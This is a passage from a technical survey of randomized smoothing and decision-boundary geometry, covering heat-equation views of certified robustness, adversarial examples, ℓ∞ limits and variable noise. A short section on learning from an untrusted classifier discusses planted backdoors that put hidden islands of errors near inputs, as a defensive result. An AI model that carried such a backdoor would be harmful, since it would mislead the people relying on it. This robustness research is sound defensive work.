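In principle, u does reveal the nearest error, if we can measure it precisely enough at very low noise levels. Varadhan's formula, from 1967, gives the distance as a limit:

−4t log u(x, t) → D² as t → 0.

For a flat boundary, u = Φ(−D/σ). When σ is small, this is close to exp(−D²/2σ²) times a factor that changes much more slowly. Since σ² = 2t, the exponential equals exp(−D²/4t). Taking the logarithm of u and multiplying by −4t therefore gives D² plus a remainder that goes to zero as t does.

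For other shapes, the argument bounds the probability of an error from above and below. A noisy copy of x can be an error only if the noise has length at least D, and the probability of that falls like exp(−D²/4t) times a power of t. For the lower bound, suppose the errors fill some volume near the closest one. Then for any small η > 0, a small ball of errors lies within D + η of x, and the Gaussian density throughout that ball is at least (4πt)^(−d/2)·exp(−(D + η)²/4t). As t → 0, only the exponents affect the limit, and because η can be arbitrarily small, both bounds give D².

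Varadhan proved his formula for heat that starts at a single point, in materials whose conductivity may vary from place to place. *Small time asymptotics of diffusion processes* (ter Elst, Robinson and Sikora, 2005) proves a version for heat that flows from one set to another. *The Shortest-Path distance on graphons* (2025) notes the case we need, in which the heat starts on a whole set and the formula gives the distance to that set.

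The table shows what happens when we apply the formula to a flat boundary at a distance of 0.5.

| Noise level σ | Share of copies that are errors | Distance from the formula | Copies needed to expect one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 0.69 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 0.00003% | 0.55 | 3.5 million |
| 0.05 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.52 | 10²³ |

The formula becomes accurate only when errors are too rare to observe. At σ = 0.05, the exponential factor alone is exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²².

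If we knew the boundary was flat, we could avoid this problem by using −σΦ⁻¹(u), which gives the exact distance at any noise level. Varadhan's formula does much worse for an island of errors. Suppose the errors fill a ball of radius 0.5 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, and the ball's nearest point is 0.5 from the image. At σ = 0.05, a noisy copy lands in the ball with probability about 10⁻¹⁷²⁵, and the formula gives a distance of 4.5. The factor (4πt)^(−d/2) and the ball's tiny volume still outweigh the exponential term, so σ would have to be far smaller for the formula to give a distance close to 0.5.

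Computer graphics researchers faced a milder form of this difficulty when measuring distances along curved surfaces. *Geodesics in Heat* (2012) shows that Varadhan's formula recovers the distance from exact temperatures but fails when they contain small numerical errors. The paper's method instead uses only the direction of the temperature gradient to reconstruct the distance. For a classifier, we would have to estimate that direction from noisy copies of the input that it misclassifies, and at low noise there are none. We could concentrate the samples where misclassification is likely, but we would first have to find those places, which is what an adversarial attack does.

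### From errors under noise to errors nearby

At higher noise levels errors are common enough to count, and we can ask how close the nearest one is likely to be. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors under noise already predict small adversarial examples. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors and the boundary is flat, then

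D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, this gives a distance of 0.23. The noise has a length of about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for a 224-by-224 photograph. So if the boundary is flat, there is an adversarial example more than 20 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is on CIFAR-10, and about 170 times closer for the photograph.

This is also the formula for the certified radius with two classes, since −Φ⁻¹(0.01) = Φ⁻¹(0.99). If 99% of noisy copies are correct at σ = 0.1, the smoothed classifier is guaranteed to keep its answer up to a distance of 0.23, and the half-space model predicts that the base classifier first fails at 0.23. The two statements agree when the boundary is flat because smoothing doesn't move a flat boundary. The guarantee holds for every base classifier, while the prediction depends on the half-space assumption.

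Ford and colleagues also have a version that doesn't need this assumption. It uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Reverse Euclidean and Gaussian isoperimetric inequalities for parallel sets with applications* (Jog, 2020) attributes to Sudakov and Tsirelson and to Borell. As in Bakry and Ledoux's inequality, half-spaces are the extreme case, with the smallest weighted boundary.

Let m(r) be the share of noisy copies within r of an error, so that m(0) = μ. As r increases, m grows at a rate equal to the weighted boundary of the region within r of an error. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, this rate is at least φ(Φ⁻¹(m))/σ, so Φ⁻¹(m) rises at a rate of at least 1/σ. It therefore reaches zero, where m is one half, by r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For any classifier with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error.

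However, this theorem applies to the noisy images, not the clean one. Suppose a classifier is correct on every input within 38.96 of a 224-by-224 photograph and wrong on everything further away. At σ = 0.1, its error rate on noisy copies is 1%, and a typical noisy copy is about 0.16 from an error, while the photograph is about 39 from the nearest one. To predict errors close to the clean image, we need to know something about the shape of the boundary, which requires experiments.

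Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with ordinary training and with noisy training, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the relationship between the noise level and the distance to the error was close to that for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than they would be with a flat boundary.

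They also attacked the noisy images, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and 200 attack steps per copy. In all five networks, the typical distance to an error was close to the largest that the isoperimetric inequality allows. Adversarial training increased this distance mainly by reducing the error rate under noise. They therefore suggest testing accuracy under noise as an easy check on a proposed defence. Several ImageNet defences that had seemed to work only because they made attacks harder to compute did not improve accuracy under noise.

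Errors under noise are hard to remove. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images at σ = 0.15 but only 77.5% on noisy test images. Under the half-space model, if the network still misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at this σ, that image has an adversarial example at a distance of about 0.35.

### Where the half-space model fails

The half-space prediction can be far off for individual images. In one of the paper's CIFAR-10 examples, 0.21% of noisy copies at σ = 0.04 were classified as frogs, and the attack found an image classified as a frog at a distance of 0.159. The paper gives the predicted distance as 0.081, although its formula yields 0.115. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as miniature poodles. The formula then gives a distance of 0.25 to the nearest "poodle", and the attack found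 one at 0.19. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away, so a prediction for one wrong class can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error.

The flat-boundary model did even worse for a network adversarially trained on handwritten digits. This network resisted small adversarial changes better than an ordinary one but handled noise no better, so its boundaries cannot be close to flat.

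The attacks may also miss the nearest error, in which case the true distance is smaller than the measured one. They might miss an island of errors too small for noise to hit, and then the measurements would fit a half-space even though the nearest error was on the island.

Other theorems start from the classifier's error rate on ordinary data instead of on noisy copies of one image. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes that lie on concentric spheres. If a classifier gets a fixed share of one sphere wrong, the average distance from that sphere's points to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows. As on the sphere of noisy copies, most points are close to any set that contains more than a negligible share of them.

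Photographs are not spread out like this. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarizes a result by Shafahi and colleagues for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. An image of a given class is either an error or within ε of one with a probability of at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of that class, compared with images spread evenly over the whole cube of pixel values. For ε = 0.5, this is above zero only if U is below 6.9. Nearly all of the cube looks like static, so the density of real photographs must be enormously higher than that where they do occur, and the bound tells us nothing about them at this distance.

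### Counting paths instead of endpoints

The path that the noise takes gives more information about the shape of the error region than its endpoint alone. A noisy copy of x is the endpoint of a Brownian path that starts at x. The smoothed score measures the fraction of these paths that end in the error region, while *Heating up decision boundaries* measures the fraction that touch it at any time. This second fraction, called the hitting probability, also solves the heat equation, but with all correctly classified inputs starting at a temperature of 0 and the boundary staying at 1.

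For a flat boundary, the hitting probability is 2Φ(−D/σ), exactly twice the error rate. A path that touches the boundary is equally likely to end on either side, so half the paths that touch it end among the errors.

A ratio other than 2 therefore suggests a different shape. The ratio is higher if the errors form a thin sheet, because many paths pass through it and end beyond it. The ratio is lower if the boundary curves around the image, because a path in many dimensions moves steadily away from its starting point and rarely comes back.

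A path is far more likely to enter a small region of errors at some point than to end there, but both probabilities can be tiny. In 100 dimensions, suppose a ball of errors has radius 0.5 and its centre is at distance 1 from the input. A path starting at the input has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹⁰ of ending inside the ball at σ = 1. The probability that it ever enters the ball is 2⁻⁹⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

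The experiments used 1,000 test images from each of CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Each image had a ball in which errors filled 1% of the volume, and Brownian paths ran long enough to reach the edge of that ball. By the isoperimetric measure that Ford and colleagues used, noisy and adversarial training both made the boundaries flatter. But the ratio of hits to errors stayed mostly below the value for a flat boundary, and it was lowest after noisy training.

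For CIFAR-10, a similar ratio comes from a boundary that curves gently around the image, with a radius about 12 times that of the ball. The boundary looks almost flat, but in 3,072 dimensions its slight curvature has a large effect. At an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is about 4.6σ from the image, compared with 2.3σ for a flat boundary. This could explain why the adversarially trained network's errors were further away than the half-space model predicted.

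The paper also reports "wiggles and pockets" that survive adversarial training. A ratio above 10, a sign of thin spikes, occurred for up to 1.3% of images after ordinary training, 2.1% after adversarial training and 2.6% after noisy training. The paths usually had 400 steps, each about a twentieth of the ball's radius long, so they could miss islands much smaller than that.

### Islands and boundary volume

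In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (November 2026) explain the appeal of randomized smoothing by supposing that a fragile classifier has many tiny islands where its answer changes drastically. Testing rarely finds these islands because they contain so little probability, but an attacker can reach one by moving an input slightly. Randomized smoothing removes them by averaging over noise.

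They measure fragility with the boundary volume, the probability that an input x from the data is within r of the decision boundary:

Bdry_r(f) = P(f(x + z) ≠ f(x) for some z with ‖z‖₂ ≤ r).

Unlike a noise average, the boundary volume counts even the smallest island in full. If every input has an island within distance r, the boundary volume is 1, even if no noisy copy ever lands on an island. For a smooth boundary and small r, the boundary volume is about 2r times the data-weighted perimeter that appears in adversarial training.

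The theory covers classifiers of standard Gaussian inputs that satisfy Bdry_r(f) ≤ Kr for every r, where a smaller K means a more robust classifier. K is at most 0.8 for a half-space and at most a constant times d^(1/4) for any convex region in d dimensions.

Smoothing such a classifier at noise level σ can change the labels of about a fraction Kσ of the data, so σ must be at most about ε/K to keep this fraction below ε. But removing islands and guaranteeing a radius r requires a σ of roughly r, which can introduce an error of about Kr. Lange and colleagues conclude that smoothing alone works well for half-spaces but introduces too much error for more complicated classifiers.

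They illustrate a problem with an earlier algorithm by Lange and Vasilyan using a thin band between two parallel flat boundaries r/100 apart. The algorithm generates noisy copies of each input, with σ proportional to r, and changes the input's label if more than 80% of the copies have a different label. This never affects a half-space, because at least half of the copies of any input stay on the same side of the boundary. But nearly every copy of an input inside the band lands outside it, so the algorithm erases the band and gives every input the same label. Ordinary smoothing at a comparable noise level would do the same, since it erases any band narrower than about 1.35σ.

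The band is correct, but heat flow erases it just as it erases an island. The loss is small in this example because, for r = 0.1, the band is 0.001 wide and contains at most 0.04% of the inputs. Erasing it matters only if we want an error rate below that, or if the correct classifier has many such bands.

### Learning a robust classifier without erasing structure

The main theorem shows that robustness does not have to cost this much accuracy. Let opt_K be the lowest error rate of any classifier with Bdry_r(f) ≤ Kr at every r. For Gaussian inputs, with any labels, the algorithm of Lange and colleagues learns a classifier h from random examples such that

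Bdry_r(h) ≤ O(Kr) and error(h) ≤ opt_K + ε.

O(Kr) means at most a constant times Kr. The learned classifier is nearly as accurate as the best robust one, and its boundary volume is larger by at most a constant factor.

The algorithm fits a polynomial Q(x, a), where a is an extra coordinate that stands for distance. Q(x, 0) is the prediction at x, while Q(x, r) and Q(x, −r) should be upper and lower limits on the predictions anywhere within r of x. To make them valid limits, the algorithm requires that

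‖∇ₓQ‖₂ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

Along a straight line from (x, r) to (y, 0), where y is within r of x, the input changes by at most r while a falls by r. The condition ensures that any increase in Q from the change in x is no larger than the decrease from the change in a, so Q(y, 0) cannot exceed Q(x, r). The same argument gives the lower limit. The algorithm then looks for a polynomial that fits the labels and keeps the average gap between the two limits small. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, proposed using an extra coordinate.

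Heat flow has a supporting role here. The algorithm enforces the condition only on average, and then smooths Q so that it holds almost everywhere, with a small allowance. The smoothing uses the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck operator, which shrinks the input slightly before adding noise, so that Gaussian data stay Gaussian. In its continuous form this is the equation

∂u/∂s = Δu − x·∇u.

Since ∇log ρ = −x for a standard Gaussian density ρ, the second term is the drift missing from HeatSmoothing. The noise level can be as low as ε/K because the limits on Q provide the robustness, and the smoothing only has to correct small violations.

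The algorithm is not practical for images. When Kr is no larger than about ε, its running time is d raised to a power of about K²/ε². With CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10³⁴⁹ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem also assumes Gaussian data. Lange and colleagues extend it to some similar distributions under an additional assumption, and show that with no assumption about the data, the number of examples needed for learning can grow exponentially with d.

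The guarantee covers most inputs but not all of them. A fraction of the data, up to a constant times Kr, may still lie within r of the boundary. A certified radius, by contrast, applies to a particular image. The method also works on a classifier we do not trust. We can use that classifier to label random Gaussian inputs, then learn a replacement from those labels. If the untrusted classifier is close to a robust one, the replacement makes nearly the same predictions, and a backdoor, even an undetected one, can affect only a small share of inputs.

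### Are real adversarial examples on islands?

A planted backdoor can put a tiny island of errors near every input, but the evidence from ordinary networks mostly suggests larger regions of errors. If tiny islands were the main problem, few noisy copies of an image would be misclassified, and a smoothed network would be accurate without noisy training. But in the class-by-class experiments of Mohapatra and colleagues, accuracy collapsed without noisy training, so errors must be very common at the distance the noise reaches. The experiments don't show what the errors look like much closer to the image.

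Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the closest misclassified input to each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, then the closest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 perpendicular directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random combinations of these directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and in most cases the boundary was also close in the combined directions. The misclassified inputs therefore form large, continuous regions near the image. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter.

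Paiton and colleagues found errors in dozens of directions perpendicular to the direction of the nearest boundary point. This contradicts the half-space model taken literally, because those directions would run parallel to a flat boundary and never meet it. The image must therefore have boundaries on many sides.

The model can still predict distances fairly well, because the number of boundaries has little effect on the calculation. Suppose 50 flat boundaries surround an image at equal distances and together cause an error rate of 1%. Each accounts for about 0.02%, which puts it 3.5σ away. A single boundary causing the same 1% would be 2.3σ away, so 50 times as many boundaries increase the predicted distance by only about half.

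Cao and Gong found in earlier work that most random points around an adversarial image received the correct label. This seems to support islands of errors, but it is also consistent with nearly flat boundaries. An attack usually stops just after it crosses the boundary. If the boundary is flat, almost half of the points around the adversarial image are on the correct side, and slight curvature in many dimensions is enough to turn this into a large majority. A majority vote over these points would therefore recover the correct label even if the attack had reached the edge of a very large region of errors.

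None of these measurements rules out additional islands. Paiton and colleagues located the boundary in their random directions with a binary search, which can miss a thin patch of errors closer to the image. They also explored only 50 of 3,072 dimensions. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, estimated a related boundary volume by sampling points and checking whether a fast attack could change their labels within a small ℓ∞ distance. In convolutional networks, the usual type for images, a smaller volume was associated with higher accuracy. But the attack can miss errors, especially islands, so the estimate can only be too low.

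Smoothing removes islands without any retraining, but it cannot fix nearly flat boundaries. An image 0.2 from a flat boundary is still 0.2 from it after smoothing, at any noise level. To move that boundary, we have to change the base classifier, for example by training it on noisy images.

Kindermans and Staats (*When adversarial examples are excusable*, 2022) tested noisy training on an artificial image-classification problem with a known true boundary between the classes. After ordinary training, they could find adversarial examples almost everywhere, even on images that people classify easily. About 90% of these errors disappeared when they allowed only changes that produced another valid image of the problem. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect without that restriction. Most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary, on images that people also find difficult.

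## Where does Gaussian smoothing stop protecting a classifier?

The certificate covers additive changes to the input with ℓ2 length below R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and its proof assumes the same noise level at every input. Many attacks do not fit this description, such as changing every pixel by a tiny amount, rotating the picture, or replacing words in a text. Researchers have also tried varying the noise between inputs or using non-Gaussian noise.

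### Small changes to every pixel

A change with an ℓ∞ size of r can have an ℓ2 length of up to r√d. For the usual r = 8/255 on a 224-by-224 photograph, that length is 12.2. To guarantee that distance with a leading score of 0.99, we need σ = 12.2/2.33, or about 5.2, where black is 0 and white is 1.

Very little of the photograph survives this noise. To reduce the noise to 0.1 by averaging neighbouring pixels, we would have to average blocks of 52 by 52 pixels, which leaves a picture of about 4 by 4 blocks. A CIFAR-10 picture needs only σ = 0.75, but its blocks must be 7 or 8 pixels wide, which also leaves about 4 by 4. Higher resolution lets us average more pixels, but the required noise grows enough to cancel the benefit. A trained denoiser does better than block averaging because it uses patterns learned from other pictures.

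The factor √d also appears in the slope bound. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size r can change the probit v by up to r times the sum of the absolute values of v's partial derivatives. That sum can be √d times the length of the gradient, so it can reach √d/σ. A flat boundary perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1) reaches this limit. At σ = 0.5 and a score of 0.99, the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius for a photograph is 0.003, less than one brightness level.

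### Can different noise remove the factor √d?

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similar guarantees for other norms. Three papers from 2020 show that the dependence on the dimension d is hard to avoid for ℓ∞.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels, symmetric, and of variance σ². With two classes, their bound on the ℓ∞ radius is

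R∞ ≤ σ / √(2d(1 − p_A)).

The proof uses a base classifier that sums the pixel values and changes its answer when the sum exceeds a threshold. The noise in this sum has variance dσ², so by Chebyshev's inequality the threshold can be at most σ√d/√(2(1 − p_A)) above the image's sum. An attacker who raises every pixel by r raises the sum by rd, which gives the bound. At a score of 0.99, the bound is 7.1σ/√d, about three times the Gaussian radius. Other noise distributions can usually improve on the Gaussian radius by less than this, because a sum of many independent draws is close to Gaussian whatever the noise in each pixel.

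Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, also allow noise that is correlated between pixels. Suppose we want a guarantee at ℓ∞ radius r for every base classifier whenever the top two scores differ by more than γ. The noisy copies of x and of x + δ must then be hard to tell apart, since otherwise some base classifier could tell them apart and its vote would change. Hiding δ takes noise that is wide in the direction of δ. The allowed changes include vectors of ℓ2 length r√d in at least d/2 perpendicular directions, and the noise has to hide all of them. Adding up these requirements gives an average variance per pixel of at least

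(r²d/800) · (1 − γ)/γ².

The required variance therefore grows in proportion to d, as it does for Gaussian noise, but the theorem's constant is small. For changes of 8 levels to a photograph and a leading score of 0.99 with two classes, the theorem requires a noise level of only 0.06, while Gaussian noise needs 5.2. The theorem shows how fast the noise must grow, but it does not rule out a distribution that works much better than Gaussian noise at today's image sizes.

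The most general result is by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, who let the noise distribution vary from input to input. They require two things of it:

- A smoothed score of at least 1/2 + s cannot fall below 1/2 within a distance r.
- For any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier has smoothed scores that differ by at least ℓ.

If s is small enough compared with ℓ, then r is at most a constant times 1/√d for the ℓ∞ norm. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate.

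The second requirement is demanding for ℓ∞, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild because the base classifier can be anything. Two photographs that differ in a single colour value, 0 in one and 1 in the other, are at an ℓ∞ distance of 1, and no useful image classifier needs to tell them apart. The block calculation shows that noise that grows like √d can preserve a coarse picture even though it violates the requirement. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a useful ℓ∞ guarantee is impossible for photographs. The practical obstacle is that a classifier would have to work from that coarse picture.

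### Using more than one probability

All three results concern guarantees that use only the class probabilities at one noise distribution. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, argue that this restriction causes the problem. They keep one noise distribution for predicting and use several others to probe the base classifier, so the guarantee can improve without reducing accuracy.

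Their main example uses uniform noise inside a ball. One class fills a cone with its tip at the input, and the other class fills the rest of the space. As the cone narrows to nothing, almost all the noise samples fall in the second class, wherever the input moves. But if the ball's radius stays fixed while the dimension d grows, the usual guarantee becomes useless, because a slightly shifted ball hardly overlaps the original, and the guarantee is calculated as if every point outside the original were misclassified.

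They prove that with uniform noise, the usual certificate is too low whenever the score rises as the ball grows. On CIFAR-10, the score rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images when they increased the ball's radius by 0.05. With enough noise distributions, their guarantee can get arbitrarily close to the smoothed classifier's true robustness, but the number of distributions their proof uses grows exponentially with d.

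For Gaussian noise, the heat equation suggests a version of this idea that takes little computation. The difference between the scores at two nearby noise levels gives an estimate of ∂u/∂t, which equals Δu. For the earlier half-space, slab and 3,072-dimensional ball, each with a score of 0.99 at the input, the Laplacian is −0.06/σ², −0.07/σ² and −2.1/σ² respectively. A second noise level can therefore distinguish the slab from the ball, even though both have the same gradient at the centre.

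Better information helps only if the smoothed classifier is more robust than its certificate guarantees. If its boundary really is flat and perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), small changes to every pixel will fool it, so no valid certificate can guarantee robustness to them.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, take a different approach. They split an image's pixels into two smaller pictures, add noise to each, classify them separately and add the scores. If the correct class scores p_l on one half and p_r on the other, the certified ℓ2 radius is

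R = (σ/√2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_l) + Φ⁻¹(p_r)).

When both smoothed scores are 0.9, the certified radius is 1.81σ, compared with the usual 1.28σ. The average of the two scores still solves the heat equation in all d dimensions. The radius is larger because the base score averages two functions that each depend on half the pixels, which rules out the worst-case flat boundary.

The gain is smaller than it looks. If both halves show the same picture, one half at noise level σ contains as much information as the whole image at √2σ, so ordinary smoothing at √2σ would reach the same score and radius. Xia and colleagues report better accuracy and larger radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but these gains probably come from how the networks learn rather than from a weaker dependence on d. Their paper describes the ordinary ℓ2 radius as shrinking like 1/√d, which is true only if σ also shrinks like 1/√d, as it does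 in their plot. An ℓ∞ attack of size r still has an ℓ2 length of r√d, so the method does not remove that factor either.

### Noise that varies between inputs

Using one σ for every image means compromising between accuracy and large radii, so several early methods chose the σ that gave each test image the largest radius. Súkeník and colleagues point out that the resulting certificates are not valid, because the σ chosen for an attacked image can differ from the one chosen for the original.

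We can use the heat equation to see how much goes wrong. If the noise level at x is σ(x), the score is u(x, σ(x)²/2). By the chain rule, its gradient is

∇u + (∂u/∂t) · σ∇σ = ∇u + σ(Δu)∇σ.

The second term is new. To find out how large it can be, we reuse the second derivatives of the Gaussian weight from the first proof of the heat equation, which give

Δu = (1/σ²) · E[F(x + σZ) · (‖Z‖₂² − d)].

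This is largest when F is 1 wherever ‖Z‖₂² exceeds d and 0 elsewhere. In high dimensions, ‖Z‖₂² is nearly normal with mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so the average amount by which it exceeds d, counting values below d as zero, is about √(2d)/√(2π) = √(d/π). So |Δu| can reach about √(d/π)/σ², which is 31/σ² for CIFAR-10 and 219/σ² for a photograph.

When ‖∇σ‖₂ reaches 1/√(2d), the extra term can be as steep as the ordinary gradient limit of 0.4/σ, which doubles the steepest possible slope. For CIFAR-10 this threshold is 0.013, which at σ = 0.5 is a change in the noise level of about 2.6% per unit of distance. For a photograph the threshold is 0.0018.

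The worst base classifier here changes its answer at a sphere of radius σ√d around the input. Nearly all noisy copies lie close to that sphere, and their distance from the input has a standard deviation of about 0.7σ in any high dimension. On CIFAR-10, increasing σ by 1.3% moves the copies outward by about one standard deviation. A slightly larger change can carry most of them across the sphere, even if the input does not move.

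Súkeník and colleagues reach the same conclusion with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, where the worst-case region is also a ball or its complement. If an ImageNet photograph has a leading score of 0.999, no guarantee can connect it to a nearby input whose noise level is below 99.4% of the photograph's. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they let σ change by at most 1% or 2% per unit of distance and made it larger for images far from their 20 nearest training images. This improved the certified radii at base noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, but not in general at 0.5. Neither clean accuracy nor the differences in accuracy between classes changed significantly.

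Dual Randomized Smoothing, published by Sun and colleagues in December 2025, avoids the extra term by keeping σ constant around each image. It shares only its name with the earlier method of Xia and colleagues. One smoothed classifier chooses a noise level for the image, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, and certifies that this choice stays the same within a radius R_σ. A second classifier uses that level to predict the label and certifies the label within a radius R_c. At any distance below the smaller of R_σ and R_c, ∇σ is zero and the ordinary slope bound applies. Each certificate gets half the allowed failure probability.

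The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed noise levels use a network without fine-tuning.

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Chosen σ, same network | 68.3% | 41.3% | 12.7% | 3.5% |
| Chosen σ, after fine-tuning | 70.5% | 45.3% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

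The method gives useful guarantees at both small and large radii, which no fixed noise level does. If we care about only one radius, a fixed level is often better. On ImageNet, the best fixed level beat the fine-tuned method at every radius Sun and colleagues list from 0 to 2.0. They report relative gains of 15% to 20% on CIFAR-10, but these are over Multiscale, an earlier method that also varies the noise. Certifying an image took 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1.

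### Heavy-tailed, uniform and Laplace noise

The heat equation requires Gaussian noise, but some other distributions lead to related equations. Noise is stable if the sum of independent draws has the same shape as a single draw. Rotationally symmetric stable noise multiplies a ripple of frequency ω by exp(−t‖ω‖₂^α) for some α between 0 and 2, so the smoothed score solves the fractional heat equation

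∂u/∂t = −(−Δ)^(α/2) u.

The operator on the right multiplies each ripple by −‖ω‖₂^α. Setting α = 2 gives the ordinary heat equation, and α = 1 gives Cauchy noise.

A guarantee still follows from the ordinary heat equation. We can generate Cauchy noise of scale t by drawing a standard normal number Y and adding Gaussian noise with σ = t/|Y|. The smoothed score is therefore an average of heat-equation solutions at random diffusion times. Averaging the limits on their slopes shows that the smoothed score's slope is at most 1/(πt), so with two classes the radius is at least πt(p_A − 1/2). However, about 8% of the noisy copies have a noise level above 10t, which would make most pictures unrecognisable. Yang and colleagues tested several rotationally symmetric distributions on CIFAR-10, including one with power-law tails, and none did better than Gaussian noise against ℓ2 attacks.

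Uniform noise does not come from any evolution of this kind. An evolution that treats every input alike multiplies each ripple by a factor that decays exponentially with time and never reaches zero, but uniform noise between −a and a completely removes a ripple of wavelength 2a because it averages over exactly one period.

Laplace noise has a density that falls off like exp(−|z|/b) in each coordinate. Averaging over it multiplies a one-dimensional ripple of frequency ω by 1/(1 + b²ω²), which is never zero. We can split Laplace noise into any number of independent, identically distributed pieces, so an evolution leads to it, though the intermediate noise is not Laplace and the rule is not local. In one dimension, the smoothed score u also satisfies u − b²u″ = F, where F is the original score. This is the implicit Euler step that HeatSmoothing is designed to approximate, so one such step is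 the same as averaging over Laplace noise.

To get a guarantee without a diffusion equation, we need only the fastest rate S(q) at which a score of q can change as the input moves. The radius for two classes is then

R = ∫ dq / S(q), from q = 1/2 to q = p_A.

For Gaussian noise and ℓ2 distance, S(q) = φ(Φ⁻¹(q))/σ, and the integral is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For uniform noise in a cube of side 2a, moving the cube by r along one axis replaces a fraction r/(2a) of its volume. S is therefore 1/(2a) for every score against attacks with limited ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). The table compares the certified ℓ1 radii, in units of σ, for noise with the same standard deviation.

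| Leading score p_A | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.77 | 1.70 |

Kumar and colleagues found that the shape of the noise had almost no effect on the base classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, so comparing distributions at equal σ is reasonable. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, uniform noise gave the highest certified accuracy against ℓ1 attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

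They also explain why the cube works well. The best shape for uniform noise is the one that loses the least volume under the worst allowed shift. This shape is a Wulff crystal, which physicists have used since 1901 to describe crystals with minimal surface energy. For ℓ1 attacks it is a cube, and for ℓ2 attacks it is a ball. A cube does badly against ℓ2 attacks because a diagonal shift loses volume along every axis at once. Kumar and colleagues show that its certified ℓ2 radius is always below 2a/√d, which is less than 0.005 for a photograph at σ = 0.5.

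### Rotations and blur

Rotating a photograph slightly can change thousands of pixels by large amounts, so an ℓ2 certificate is of little use. We can instead add noise to the angle. Let U(θ, t) be the average score of the picture after a rotation by θ + √(2t)Z. If rotations combine exactly, U satisfies

∂U/∂t = ∂²U/∂θ².

This is the heat equation in one dimension, the angle, so the number of pixels no longer matters. With σ = 10° and a leading score of 0.9, the smoothed classifier's prediction does not change under any rotation of up to 12.8°. The certificate does not cover attacks that also change individual pixels.

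On a pixel grid, two rotations in a row do not exactly equal one larger rotation, because each one interpolates between pixels and can cut off corners. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) calls a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with some other parameter. Translation and Gaussian blur are resolvable, and the paper derives the usual radius for them, measured in the transformation's parameter. Blur is itself a heat flow, this time within the picture, and amounts of blur add up by the semigroup property. Gaussian noise is a problem for the amount of blur because a negative draw would mean running the heat equation backward, so the noise should take only positive values.

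Pixelation and zoom blur are not resolvable, so Hao and colleagues train a network to approximate the transformation. The network encodes the picture and the transformation's parameter separately, adds the two encodings and decodes the sum. Hao and colleagues then add Gaussian noise to both the parameter and the sum. If the parameter's encoding is linear, the combined noise is still Gaussian, and the score solves a diffusion equation in these new coordinates, where the speed of diffusion depends on direction.

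The formula for the resulting radius divides by a factor M ≥ 1, which measures how far the transformation is from simple addition in the encoded space. The certificate directly covers only the imitation, so it also needs a bound on how much the imitation differs from the real transformation. Hao and colleagues derive one and argue that the difference is negligible in practice.

### Edits to text

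We cannot add Gaussian noise to a word, so Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, add it to the vectors inside a language model. They also hide the words that most affect the prediction. They tested a film-review classifier against three attacks that replace words. Average accuracy under attack was 11% with ordinary training, 50% with noise alone and 65% with both.

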